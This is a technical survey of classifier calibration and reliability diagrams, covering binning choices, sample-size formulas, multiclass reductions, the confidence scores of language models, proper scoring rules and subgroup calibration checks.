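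Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a matching result for confidence intervals. If a 95% interval for μ(f) must be valid for every possible distribution of scores and outcomes, and the scores are continuous, then for some distribution its average width is at least 0.45, even with unlimited data. This is because an interval this general must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, about 95% of the time, and no narrow interval can do that when the event has a 50% chance of happening. Their theorem extends one from *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020), which concerns the probability given everything known about a case, not only its score.

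Real classifiers probably do not have calibration curves that reverse direction a billion times. Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that neural networks should have fairly smooth curves, but it relies on conditions that nobody can check. They expect sudden jumps in the curves of decision trees and random forests trained on features that take only a few values. A sample cannot confirm that a curve is smooth, so an analyst has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the classifier.

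### The assumption behind each method

Every method of drawing or testing a calibration curve rules out the billion-cell example in some way.

| Method | Assumption or restriction | Result when the curve violates it |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for each score | The classifier gives few distinct scores | Most bins hold a single case |
| Wider bins, kernel smoothing, T-Cal | The curve changes slowly with the score | Rapid swings average out |
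| Isotonic regression, honest bands, monotone sweep | The curve never falls | Falling stretches look flat |
| Logistic recalibration | The curve is a straight line in log-odds | Other shapes disappear |
| Cumulative differences, SmoothECE | Errors at neighbouring scores may cancel | Cancelling errors do not count |

Few distinct scores are the easiest case, because each score then has its own sample of outcomes. Gupta and colleagues give intervals for this case that hold for all the scores at once. With B distinct scores and N_b cases at score b, every true frequency is, with probability at least 1 − α, within

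√(2V_b · ln(3B/α)/N_b) + 3 · ln(3B/α)/N_b

of the observed one, where V_b is the variance of the outcomes at that score. With ten scores, a variance of 0.16 and 95% confidence, a margin of ±0.05 takes about 1,490 cases per score, six times the 246 for a single ordinary interval. Covering ten scores at once accounts for only part of this. Standard 99.5% intervals, one for each score, would need about 500 cases each.

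Replacing a classifier's continuous scores with a limited set of B values gives it this property. Histogram binning does this directly, but it needs about B/ε² cases to reach a calibration error of ε because it estimates each value from only the cases in that bin. Kumar and colleagues propose first fitting a smooth correction to all the cases, then averaging the corrected scores within each bin. Their method needs only about B + 1/ε² cases if some curve in the chosen family fits well. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 bins per class, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

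Isotonic recalibration also produces a limited set of values, but their number isn't set in advance. Rossellini and colleagues cite an earlier result that its calibration error shrinks like n^(−1/3) if the curve's total rise and fall is limited. Their own assumption-free bound shrinks more slowly. Neither result shows how miscalibrated the original scores were.

If the calibration curve is smooth, a test can detect steadily smaller errors as the data grows. For a yes-or-no event, Lee and colleagues show that the smallest calibration error any test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s+1)), where n is the number of cases and s measures how smooth the curve is. If the curve has a limited slope (s = 1), the rate is n^(−2/5), so halving the detectable error takes between five and six times as much data. The best number of bins for the test also grows like n^(2/5), which gives about 40 bins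 for 10,000 cases, more than the cube-root rule gives for a diagram. A test can use noisier bins than a diagram because it needs only their combined evidence.

Since s is unknown, T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects calibration if any test finds a large enough error, using a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated tests. Smoothness affects T-Cal's power to detect errors but not its false-alarm rate. In simulations with a rapidly oscillating curve, T-Cal detected finer oscillations as the sample grew from 2,000 to 10,000. A test based on binned ECE with a fixed number of bins did not improve, because the oscillations were narrower than its bins.

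T-Cal and binned ECE sometimes disagreed on real networks. Lee and colleagues recalibrated the network MobileNet-v2 in several ways and tested each version on 8,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. T-Cal rejected the version recalibrated with polynomial scaling, which had an ECE of 1.69%, but not the one recalibrated with isotonic regression, which had a higher ECE of 1.76%. Such a small difference in ECE is little evidence that one version is better calibrated, since a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 1.4% with 15 bins and 8,000 cases.

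If the calibration curve never falls, only a limited amount of error can cancel inside a bin. Across a bin, the error μ(f) − f can rise by no more than the curve does and fall by no more than the bin's width. Adding up these limits shows that, with unlimited data, binned ECE with m equal-count bins falls short of the true value by at most 1/m, or 0.01 with 100 bins. Monotonicity also makes confidence bands possible with continuous scores, although the honest band needs at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow.

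Cumulative differences and SmoothECE need no assumption about the curve because they combine deviations across nearby scores instead of estimating the curve at each score. In the billion-cell example, the cumulative plot stays nearly level and SmoothECE is close to zero, so by both measures the classifier looks calibrated. Moving every score by less than a millionth could make it calibrated, so this is a reasonable conclusion for a user who acts on ranges of scores.

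### Sample sizes in medicine

Medical statisticians have rules for sample size, usually stated as numbers of events because many outcomes are rare. In their guide to calibration, Van Calster and colleagues repeat a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a flexible calibration curve. They add that the effect of disease prevalence needs more research. If 1% of patients have the outcome, a sample needs about 20,000 patients to include 200 events.

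Seeing the rough shape of a calibration curve requires at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. Splitting those 400 patients into tenths leaves 40 in each group, and the margin of error at a risk of 50% is about ±15 percentage points. A smooth curve pools more patients at each point, but with this sample size it still cannot show a deviation of two or three percentage points.

Riley and colleagues have since developed formulas that start from the precision the analyst wants. One concerns the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 when the predicted risks are right on average. If a fraction φ of patients have the event, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √((1 − φ)/(nφ)), so the study needs

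n = (1 − φ) / (φ · SE²)

patients. An interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires a standard error of 0.051. That takes about 380 patients if half of them have the event, 3,500 if 10% do and 38,000 if 1% do. In each case the study observes between 190 and 380 events, so the older rule of 200 gives the right order of magnitude for this purpose.

Another formula gives the sample size needed to estimate the calibration slope, and the result depends heavily on how the predicted risks are spread. For a calibrated model, estimating the slope to within ±0.2 takes about 450 patients if the risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but about 11,000 if they all lie between 5% and 15%, because a narrow range of risks provides little information about the slope. Analysts therefore need a rough idea of the distribution of predicted risks before collecting data, and can often get one from an earlier study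 of the same model.

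## Diagrams for many classes and for language models

A rain forecast needs only one number, because the chance of a dry day is whatever remains. A classifier with three classes, such as dry, rain and snow, gives three probabilities that add up to 1, so two of them can vary freely. With K classes, K − 1 can vary. The calibration curve then becomes a function of the whole list of probabilities q = (q_1, …, q_K):

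μ_k(q) = P(Y = k | q)

The classifier is fully calibrated when μ_k(q) = q_k for every class k and every list q that it gives.

This function cannot be drawn on a flat plot, and test sets rarely have enough cases to estimate it. Bins 0.1 wide divide the scores of a two-class classifier into 10 groups, those of a three-class classifier into 100, and those of a K-class classifier into 10^(K−1). With ten classes there are a billion groups, so a test set of 10,000 images would leave almost all of them empty. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, describe full calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. Analysts therefore reduce the problem to yes-or-no events, which can be plotted on ordinary reliability diagrams.

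### Three ways to reduce the problem

Suppose a forecaster uses only two forecasts, each on half of the days. The numbers come from *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, where the classes are unnamed. Each cell gives the forecast probability, with the observed frequency in brackets.

| Forecast | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Second | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0 (0.2) |

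All six probabilities are wrong, by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The most common reduction keeps only the confidence in the top class and treats "the prediction is correct" as the event. In the example, the forecaster predicts "dry" with the first forecast and "rain" with the second, both with a confidence of 0.6, so the diagram has a single point. The predictions are correct on 70% of days with the first forecast and 50% with the second, or 60% overall, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal.

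A top-class diagram also leaves out every probability below the highest. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose classifier gives 0.9 to "no creature" and the remaining 0.1 to either "person" or "animal". The two forecasts look the same on the diagram, although the car might need to react differently to them.

Another option is to draw one diagram for each class. For the weather forecaster, the snow diagram has points at (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.2), and the dry and rain diagrams have two points each. All six points lie off the diagonal, so these diagrams show every error. However, they need far more data. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 50,000 test photographs include only about 50 of each, and nearly all the scores for any one class are close to 0.

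Gupta and Ramdas propose a third reduction, which splits the top-class diagram by predicted class. They argue for the split because people always receive the prediction together with its confidence. A patient who hears "disease D, 60%" wants to know how often patients who hear the same thing have D, not how often the classifier is right across all the diseases it predicts at 60%. In their example, the classifier always reports a confidence of 0.6. It gives half of the patients one diagnosis, which is correct 20% of the time, and the other half a different diagnosis, which is always correct. The ordinary top-class diagram looks perfect because overall accuracy is 60%, but the average gap in the split diagrams is 0.4.

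For the weather forecaster, the split gives a point at (0.6, 0.7) for "dry" and one at (0.6, 0.5) for "rain". Snow has no diagram because it never has the highest probability. The diagrams therefore don't show that the forecaster gives a 0% chance of snow on days when it snows one time in five.

Lane's claim that per-class calibration is more restrictive than top-class calibration is only partly true. A class with a score above 0.5 always has the highest score, so above 0.5 a classifier that passes every per-class diagram also passes the other two kinds. Below 0.5, the same score can belong to the top class in one case and to the runner-up in another. Errors in these two groups can cancel in the per-class diagram but still appear in the top-class one.

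### Hidden errors in a real network

Gupta and Ramdas drew both kinds of top-class diagram for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used ten equal-width bins, and nearly 92% of the test images fell into the top one. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, accuracy matched the mean confidence of 0.545 almost exactly, but predictions of one class there were correct about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90% of the time. In the top bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one class, which made up about 8% of all test images.

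Across four networks, binned ECE was often two to three times as high after the split. Part of this increase is probably noise. The nine lower bins together hold about 800 of the 10,000 test images, so each predicted class has only around ten images in a typical bin, and chance alone could move its accuracy there by 15 points or more. The 0.05 gap in the top bin is more convincing because it is based on several hundred images.

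A classifier can also look calibrated in all three kinds of diagram and still be miscalibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives an example with six equally common forecasts. As before, the weather labels are not from the paper, and the observed frequencies are in brackets.

| Forecast | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Second | 0.1 (0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
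| Third | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| Fourth | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Fifth | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| Sixth | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

Each forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points for both dry and rain, but these errors cancel in the per-class diagrams. For example, the forecaster gives dry a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where the frequencies of dry are 20% and 0%, which average 10%. The average frequency also matches the predicted probability at every other score, so all the per-class points lie on the diagonal. The top-class confidence is always 0.6, and the predictions are correct 60% of the time, both overall and for each predicted class.

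### Arrows on a triangle

With three classes, a two-dimensional diagram can show what these reductions miss. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* plots the forecasts inside a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one class and the centre for equal probabilities. The analyst divides the triangle into bins and draws an arrow in each one, from the average forecast to the observed class frequencies. If the classifier is calibrated, the arrows are very short. Colours show how many cases each bin holds.

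For the six forecasts in the table, all the arrows run parallel to the side between dry and rain, three towards dry and three towards rain. They show that the forecaster confuses these two classes and is right about snow.

The triangle shows all three classes in the same way, whereas a plot of only two on ordinary axes would look different depending on which class the analyst dropped. Four classes need a tetrahedron, and a full diagram for five or more is impossible.

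For more classes, the analyst can merge some of them. The paper combines the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into groups of three, three and four, and plots the forecasts of LeNet, a small neural network, with 25 bins and with 100. The arrows are short where most forecasts lie, which is consistent with a calibrated classifier. Like any other reduction, merging hides some errors, in this case those between classes in the same group. The diagrams also leave out consistency bars to avoid clutter, so a long arrow in a sparse bin is hard to interpret.

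### Older and newer networks

Top-class diagrams became standard in machine learning after Guo and colleagues used them to compare LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network from 2016. The diagrams grouped each network's predictions on the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images into 15 equal-width bins.

| Network | Errors | Binned ECE | Binned ECE after temperature scaling |
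|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |

The newer network made far fewer mistakes, but its confidence was much too high. Its accuracy was 72%, while its average confidence was about 89% if every bin lay below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues found that miscalibration grew with a network's depth and width, with batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training), and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that these features cause overconfidence, but they suggested a mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

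Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence but never changes the predicted class. The analyst chooses T on separate data. The resulting ECE of 1.26% is about what random variation alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated network.

Later studies did not find a steady trend towards overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, using 100 equal-count bins. The most recent families, especially those that did not use convolutions (filters that scan an image piece by piece), were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger networks were somewhat worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found, but the differences between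 families mattered more. Using 300 times as much data for initial training had no consistent effect on calibration.

Networks can also be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) used 15 equal-count bins and found that three more recent networks were underconfident on ImageNet, with points above the diagonal. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

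Networks usually become too confident on unfamiliar images, and this shift partly cancelled the original error of the underconfident networks. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The results did not carry over to four sets of medical images, on which convolutional networks were better calibrated whatever their generation. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) report in *Socrates Loss* that changing only the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, can make a network underconfident, or overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. A diagram for one network on one test set is therefore weak evidence about other networks or test sets.

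### Where a language model's score comes from

Diagrams for language models usually plot the share of correct answers against the model's confidence in its answer. An image classifier outputs that confidence with its prediction, but researchers have to choose among several common ways to obtain it from a language model.

- Token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) before writing it. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the score. This works less well for free-text answers, because one answer can have many wordings and the probability belongs to the wording.
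- Stated confidence. The prompt asks the model to write down a probability that its answer is correct.
- Agreement. The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of responses that agree. Ten responses allow only ten different scores, so each score can have its own bin.

The choice between token probabilities and stated confidence can change the diagram substantially, even for identical answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the average stated confidence of the models it tested was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, answered 15.7% of the questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.497 with token probabilities and 0.783 with stated confidence. Some responses contained no confidence that a program could extract, so they cannot appear on a diagram.

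The wording of the request also affects calibration. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it gave a number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, lowered the ECE on two sets of questions and raised it on a third.

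Stated confidences also may not behave like probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for a confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, and the average total was above 100% with every method. It also found that, on a set of maths problems, the stated confidence of one small model, Qwen3 (4B), was 10 percentage points higher when an answer was presented as its own than when it was presented as the user's. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most models that answer questions about images were overconfident in many bins, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task.

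The score also depends on when the model gives it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train models to state a confidence before reasoning about a question, which estimates how likely the model is to solve it, and another after answering, which estimates how likely that particular answer is to be correct. Their diagrams use the confidence stated after answering.

### What counts as correct

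A weather forecaster can observe the weather, but a person or program has to grade a language model's answers. Finlay and colleagues used four test sets and several grading methods.

| Test set | Questions | Responses per question | How they marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (maths problems) | 1,000 | 3 | Rules and symbolic checks, then a language model if needed |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1,000 | 3 | A language model |
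| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4,326 | 3 | A language model |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 12, with the options shuffled | Matching the chosen letter |

Grading errors move the points vertically. If a language model judge rejects one in ten correct answers and makes no other mistakes, a calibrated model's point at 0.9 drops to 0.81, and the model looks overconfident.

The 2,376 responses on GPQA are repeated answers to only 198 questions, and a model that misunderstands a question will probably get it wrong most of the time. Error bars that assume the responses are independent would then be too short, as with correlated weather.

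Some questions have no single correct answer, but the usual calibration methods assume one correct label for each case, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out. Suppose that 70% of people who look at a blurred photograph call it a cat, and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If the test set records only the majority's choice, every photograph like this one is labelled "cat". The diagram then plots these photographs at (0.7, 1), and the classifier looks badly underconfident even though its probability matches the share of people who say "cat".

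### Why stated confidence piles up on round values

Language models tend to give the same few confidence values. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six newer models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on 3,136 questions from three test sets. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was correct on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was correct on 79% of them.

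Training text is one likely cause. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that percentages in a large collection of such text peak at 0, 50 and 100 and at other multiples of 5 and 10. People also use these numbers loosely. Of 100 sampled uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty.

Dai and Wang tested the idea by changing the scale. When they raised its lower end to 60, the confidence scores still clustered near the top. Models also kept preferring round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73. Both results suggest that the scores partly reflect writing habits, not only certainty. Every model's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, but the gain was modest. For GPT-5.2, the efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is ideal.

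The pile-up means one or two points carry most of the information on the diagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at 100 have a gap of 0.21 and make up 68.4% of the total, so they contribute about 0.14 to its ECE of 0.15. The 14 values outside its top three share about 8% of the answers, or roughly 18 answers each, which is too few to show a curve. The study's default of ten equal-width bins also puts 95 and 100 in the same bin. Giving each common value its own point avoids this.

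Sometimes the prompt sets the bins. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model chooses among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The analyst can then plot only the bin midpoints, which can create false gaps.

### Sparse bins in CALIBER

Finlay and colleagues use ten bins and leave out any with fewer than ten answers. This rule removes the noisiest points but is still lenient, since a bin with ten independent answers has a margin of error of about ±0.3 when half are correct.

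On the maths problems, their smaller model (7 billion parameters) had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method that states confidence only once. They chose which version of each model to report partly by its ECE on the same 1,000 questions, so these figures may be slightly too low. For the larger model (30 billion parameters), four methods had ECEs between 0.022 and 0.029. A calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.03 by chance with this many answers, so the ranking of these four methods means little.

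One of the four, CoCA-lite, outputs its confidence before reasoning and gives almost the same number every time. Finlay and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained their model's initial confidence together with everything else from the start. They attribute the collapse to a weak training signal, because all responses to a question share the same target.

They omit CoCA-lite from the GPQA and SimpleQA diagrams because its confidences fill only one or two bins, too few to form a curve. Even one or two points would have been informative, because the smaller CoCA-lite model's points on SimpleQA would have been far below the diagonal. That model was correct 5.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.661, which implies an average confidence of about 0.72.

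## What a curve on the diagonal can hide

The smaller CoCA-lite model had an accuracy of 0.054 on SimpleQA. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.054, its reliability diagram would have had a single point, exactly on the diagonal, but the confidence would not have helped anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### The base-rate forecast

Anyone who knows an event's overall frequency, or base rate, can make a calibrated forecast by predicting that rate every time. Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call it perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions.

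For the eight rain forecasts, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but its Brier score is twice as bad as the original forecasts' because it doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use two equally common kinds of case to show what a calibrated forecast can lose. The event happens in 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A classifier that gives every case a score of 0.5 is calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases. Its Brier score is 0.25, while a classifier that gave 0.9 and 0.1 would have a Brier score of 0.09. Recalibration cannot remove this difference of 0.16, because both kinds of case would still share a score. Only a score that uses more of the information about each case can separate them.

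Xenopoulos and colleagues trained a neural network on a single feature unrelated to the classes. The network became a base-rate forecaster, always giving the most common class its base rate of 50%, and the binned ECE for that class was zero. They count this as a reason to draw the diagram, because a lone point at 0.5 looks suspicious and an ECE of zero does not.

### A trivial recalibration

With many classes, a constant confidence is harder to notice because the classifier can keep its accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge demonstrated this with a method they call mean replacement, which measures the network's accuracy on a calibration set and uses it as the confidence of every later prediction. The method keeps each predicted class and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

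They tested it on a Vision Transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. They used 10,000 photographs to fit each recalibration method and 40,000 to test it, with 15 bins.

| Recalibration | Accuracy | Binned ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.0506 | infinite | 0.272 |
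| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.0453 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE and loses no accuracy, so it would look like the best method in a paper that reported only those two numbers. It also ranks best on SmoothECE. Because it gives every photograph the same confidence, there is only one bin, and the ECE is just the difference in accuracy between the two sets of photographs. Chance alone would make that difference about 0.003.

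Mean replacement made both the log loss and the Brier score (here summed over all 1,000 classes) worse. When the prediction is wrong, the true class has received only an equal share of the leftover 0.15, or about 0.00015. Each such mistake adds a log loss of about 8.8, and together they account for nine tenths of the total. The original network usually has a lower log loss on its mistakes because it gives more probability to plausible alternatives.

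Chidambaram and Ge point out that many influential papers, including those by Guo and colleagues and by Minderer and colleagues, focus on ECE and accuracy. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but they want new work to report a proper scoring rule as well. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, does this by treating the Brier score and log loss as its main results and ECE as secondary, so that a constant predictor can't look strong.

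The scoring rule has to cover all the classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is always wrong and always gives its prediction a confidence of 0.002. Its point lies almost on the diagonal. Its Brier score is 0.000004 when computed only from the top-class confidence, which is close to the perfect score of 0, but about 1 when computed over all the classes.

### Calibration-sharpness diagrams

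Chidambaram and Ge also changed the diagram itself. For a yes-or-no event, the average Brier penalty among cases with score f splits into two parts:

average penalty = μ(f)(1 − μ(f)) + (μ(f) − f)²

The full penalty has two parts. One is the calibration error, which is zero on the diagonal. The other, called the sharpness gap, is what would remain after perfect recalibration. With many classes, the gap can be computed by subtracting the calibration error of the top-class confidence from the full penalty.

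A calibration-sharpness diagram draws a kernel-smoothed calibration curve with a band around it. The band's width at each confidence is the sharpness gap multiplied by the density of predictions there, so a wide band marks a region where many predictions receive large penalties. The band looks like a confidence band but doesn't show uncertainty about the curve. A separate plot shows the density of predictions.

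On this diagram, mean replacement has a single band around one confidence, so large that Chidambaram and Ge gave its panel a different vertical scale. An ordinary diagram with 15 bins suggests that histogram binning is worse calibrated than isotonic regression around 0.2, but the density plot shows that histogram binning makes almost no predictions there. It is worse mainly because its band is wider where most of its predictions fall.

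Some of the band's width comes from uncertainty that no classifier could remove, such as when a photograph could reasonably belong to either of two classes. Bands can therefore be compared only between classifiers tested on the same cases.

### Histograms and discrimination diagrams

A simpler addition is the score histogram, which many reliability diagrams already have. A base-rate forecaster's histogram is a single spike. A calibrated classifier's expected Brier score equals that of the base-rate forecast minus the variance of the classifier's scores, so a wider histogram means better forecasts. The eight rain forecasts have a variance of 0.075, so a calibrated forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.175 instead of 0.25.

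The histogram is misleading when the classifier is not calibrated, since even random scores can be widely spread. The CORP discrimination diagram of Dimitriadis and colleagues solves this by adding a second histogram. The one along the top shows the original scores, and the one at the right shows them after isotonic recalibration, which pulls uninformative scores together.

Two of the Niamey rain forecasts, EMOS (the statistically corrected model runs) and Logistic, have nearly equal miscalibration (MCB of 0.018 and 0.017) but differ in discrimination (DSC of 0.030 and 0.056). For the Brier score, DSC is the variance of the recalibrated scores, so the histogram at the right has a standard deviation of about 0.17 for EMOS and 0.24 for Logistic. A reader can see from the histograms which forecast better separates wet days from dry ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues concede that the diagram is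 harder to interpret directly than the usual pair of separate plots.

### The triptych

In a 2023 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend three plots side by side, which they call a triptych. The CORP reliability diagram shows calibration, the ROC curve shows discrimination, and the Murphy diagram shows overall performance.

A cut-off turns the scores into yes-or-no predictions. An ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the hit rate (the share of events with scores above the cut-off) against the false alarm rate (the share of non-events above it) for every possible cut-off. For the eight rain forecasts, a cut-off of 0.65 catches three of the four rainy days with no false alarms, and a cut-off of 0.35 catches all four with one false alarm among the four dry days. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day has a higher score than a randomly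 chosen dry one, here 15 out of 16. Like DSC, the ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases.

A Murphy diagram shows how useful the forecasts are to people with different priorities. Someone who minds being caught in the rain three times as much as carrying an umbrella needlessly should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who acts when the probability exceeds θ incurs a loss of 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a missed event, and the Murphy curve plots the average loss at each θ. At θ = 0.25, a person using the eight forecasts carries an umbrella needlessly twice and is never caught in the rain, for an average loss of 0.125. With the constant forecast of 0.5, they carry it needlessly four times, for an average loss of 0.25.

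The height of the curve in a Murphy diagram at θ = 0.5 is the share of wrong predictions, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is lower than another's everywhere is better under every proper scoring rule. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* applies the triptych to thunderstorm forecasts and marks the thresholds 9.5% and 29.5% on the Murphy diagram so that readers can compare forecasts at those thresholds.

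Dimitriadis and colleagues tried the triptych on day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 577 days, on 30.3% of which a flare occurred.

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The NOAA and ASSA forecasts both have reliability curves close to the diagonal. The ROC curves separate them clearly, and NOAA's Murphy curve is below ASSA's at every threshold. MCSTAT has the worst Brier score, but much of that score comes from miscalibration, which an analyst can correct. With perfect recalibration, its Brier score would be about 0.159, while ASSA's would still be 0.176.

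Economists' average forecast of US recessions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was reasonably well calibrated at every horizon, but it was less useful at longer ones. In a sample of 61 quarters, its discrimination (DSC) fell from 0.104 one quarter ahead to 0.018 four quarters ahead. At four quarters, its Brier score was the same as the base-rate forecast's.

### Errors that cancel between groups

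Even with good discrimination and a curve on the diagonal, a model's scores may not suit every kind of case. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease, and half of the patients at each predicted risk are young and half are old. The table shows the share who have the disease.

| Predicted risk | Younger patients | Older patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
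| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Every prediction is off by ten percentage points, yet the curve for the whole population lies on the diagonal at all three scores. Narrower bins can reveal errors that cancel within a bin, but here each score already has its own bin, and more data wouldn't help either. To see the errors, the analyst has to draw a separate curve for each age group.

Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, propose a plot for variables that take many values, such as age. With the variable on the horizontal axis, two loess curves show the classifier's actual error rate and the error rate that its confidence implies. Kelly and Smyth also define VECE, a summary number computed like binned ECE but with bins over the variable instead of the score.

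The first example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease, tested on 15,000 patients after recalibration with an S-shaped curve. Its reliability diagram lies almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.74%. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of nearly 0.9% by chance, so the diagram shows no sign of a problem. But the network was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones, and the VECE for age was 2.04%.

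The effect was larger for a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns over $50,000 a year.

| Version of the network | ECE | VECE for age |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Recalibrated by score | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Recalibrated separately by age group | 1.64% | 2.11% |

The original network was overconfident at every score and every age, so no errors canceled, and both measures equal its average confidence minus its accuracy. Recalibrating by score lowered its confidence by roughly the same amount at all ages, which left it overconfident for people aged 35 to 65 and underconfident for everyone else.

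Kelly and Smyth prove that a two-class classifier can have an ECE of 0 and a VECE of 25%, and that this VECE approaches 50% as the number of classes grows. The reverse is also possible, so their plot can supplement a reliability diagram but not replace it. The problem does not always occur. On a set of Yelp reviews, ordinary recalibration reduced the VECE for review length to 0.37%. The method also handles only one variable at a time, so a plot by age, for example, would miss errors that cancel between older men and older women.

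### Exploring groups with Calibrate

Analysts usually check subgroups by filtering the data by hand. Xenopoulos and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, all of whom did this, and built an interactive tool, Calibrate, to make it quicker. When a user drags across a histogram of a feature, such as age, the tool draws the reliability diagram for the selected cases. When the user drags across part of the diagram, the tool lists the cases there, with a table of right and wrong predictions.

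Calibrate draws a "learned" diagram as well as the binned one. It trains a second model, a type of boosted decision tree, to predict the outcome from the score alone, and plots that model's predictions. On a breast cancer dataset, the binned diagram changed greatly when the number of bins went from eight to ten, but the learned curve hardly moved when Xenopoulos and colleagues varied its main setting.

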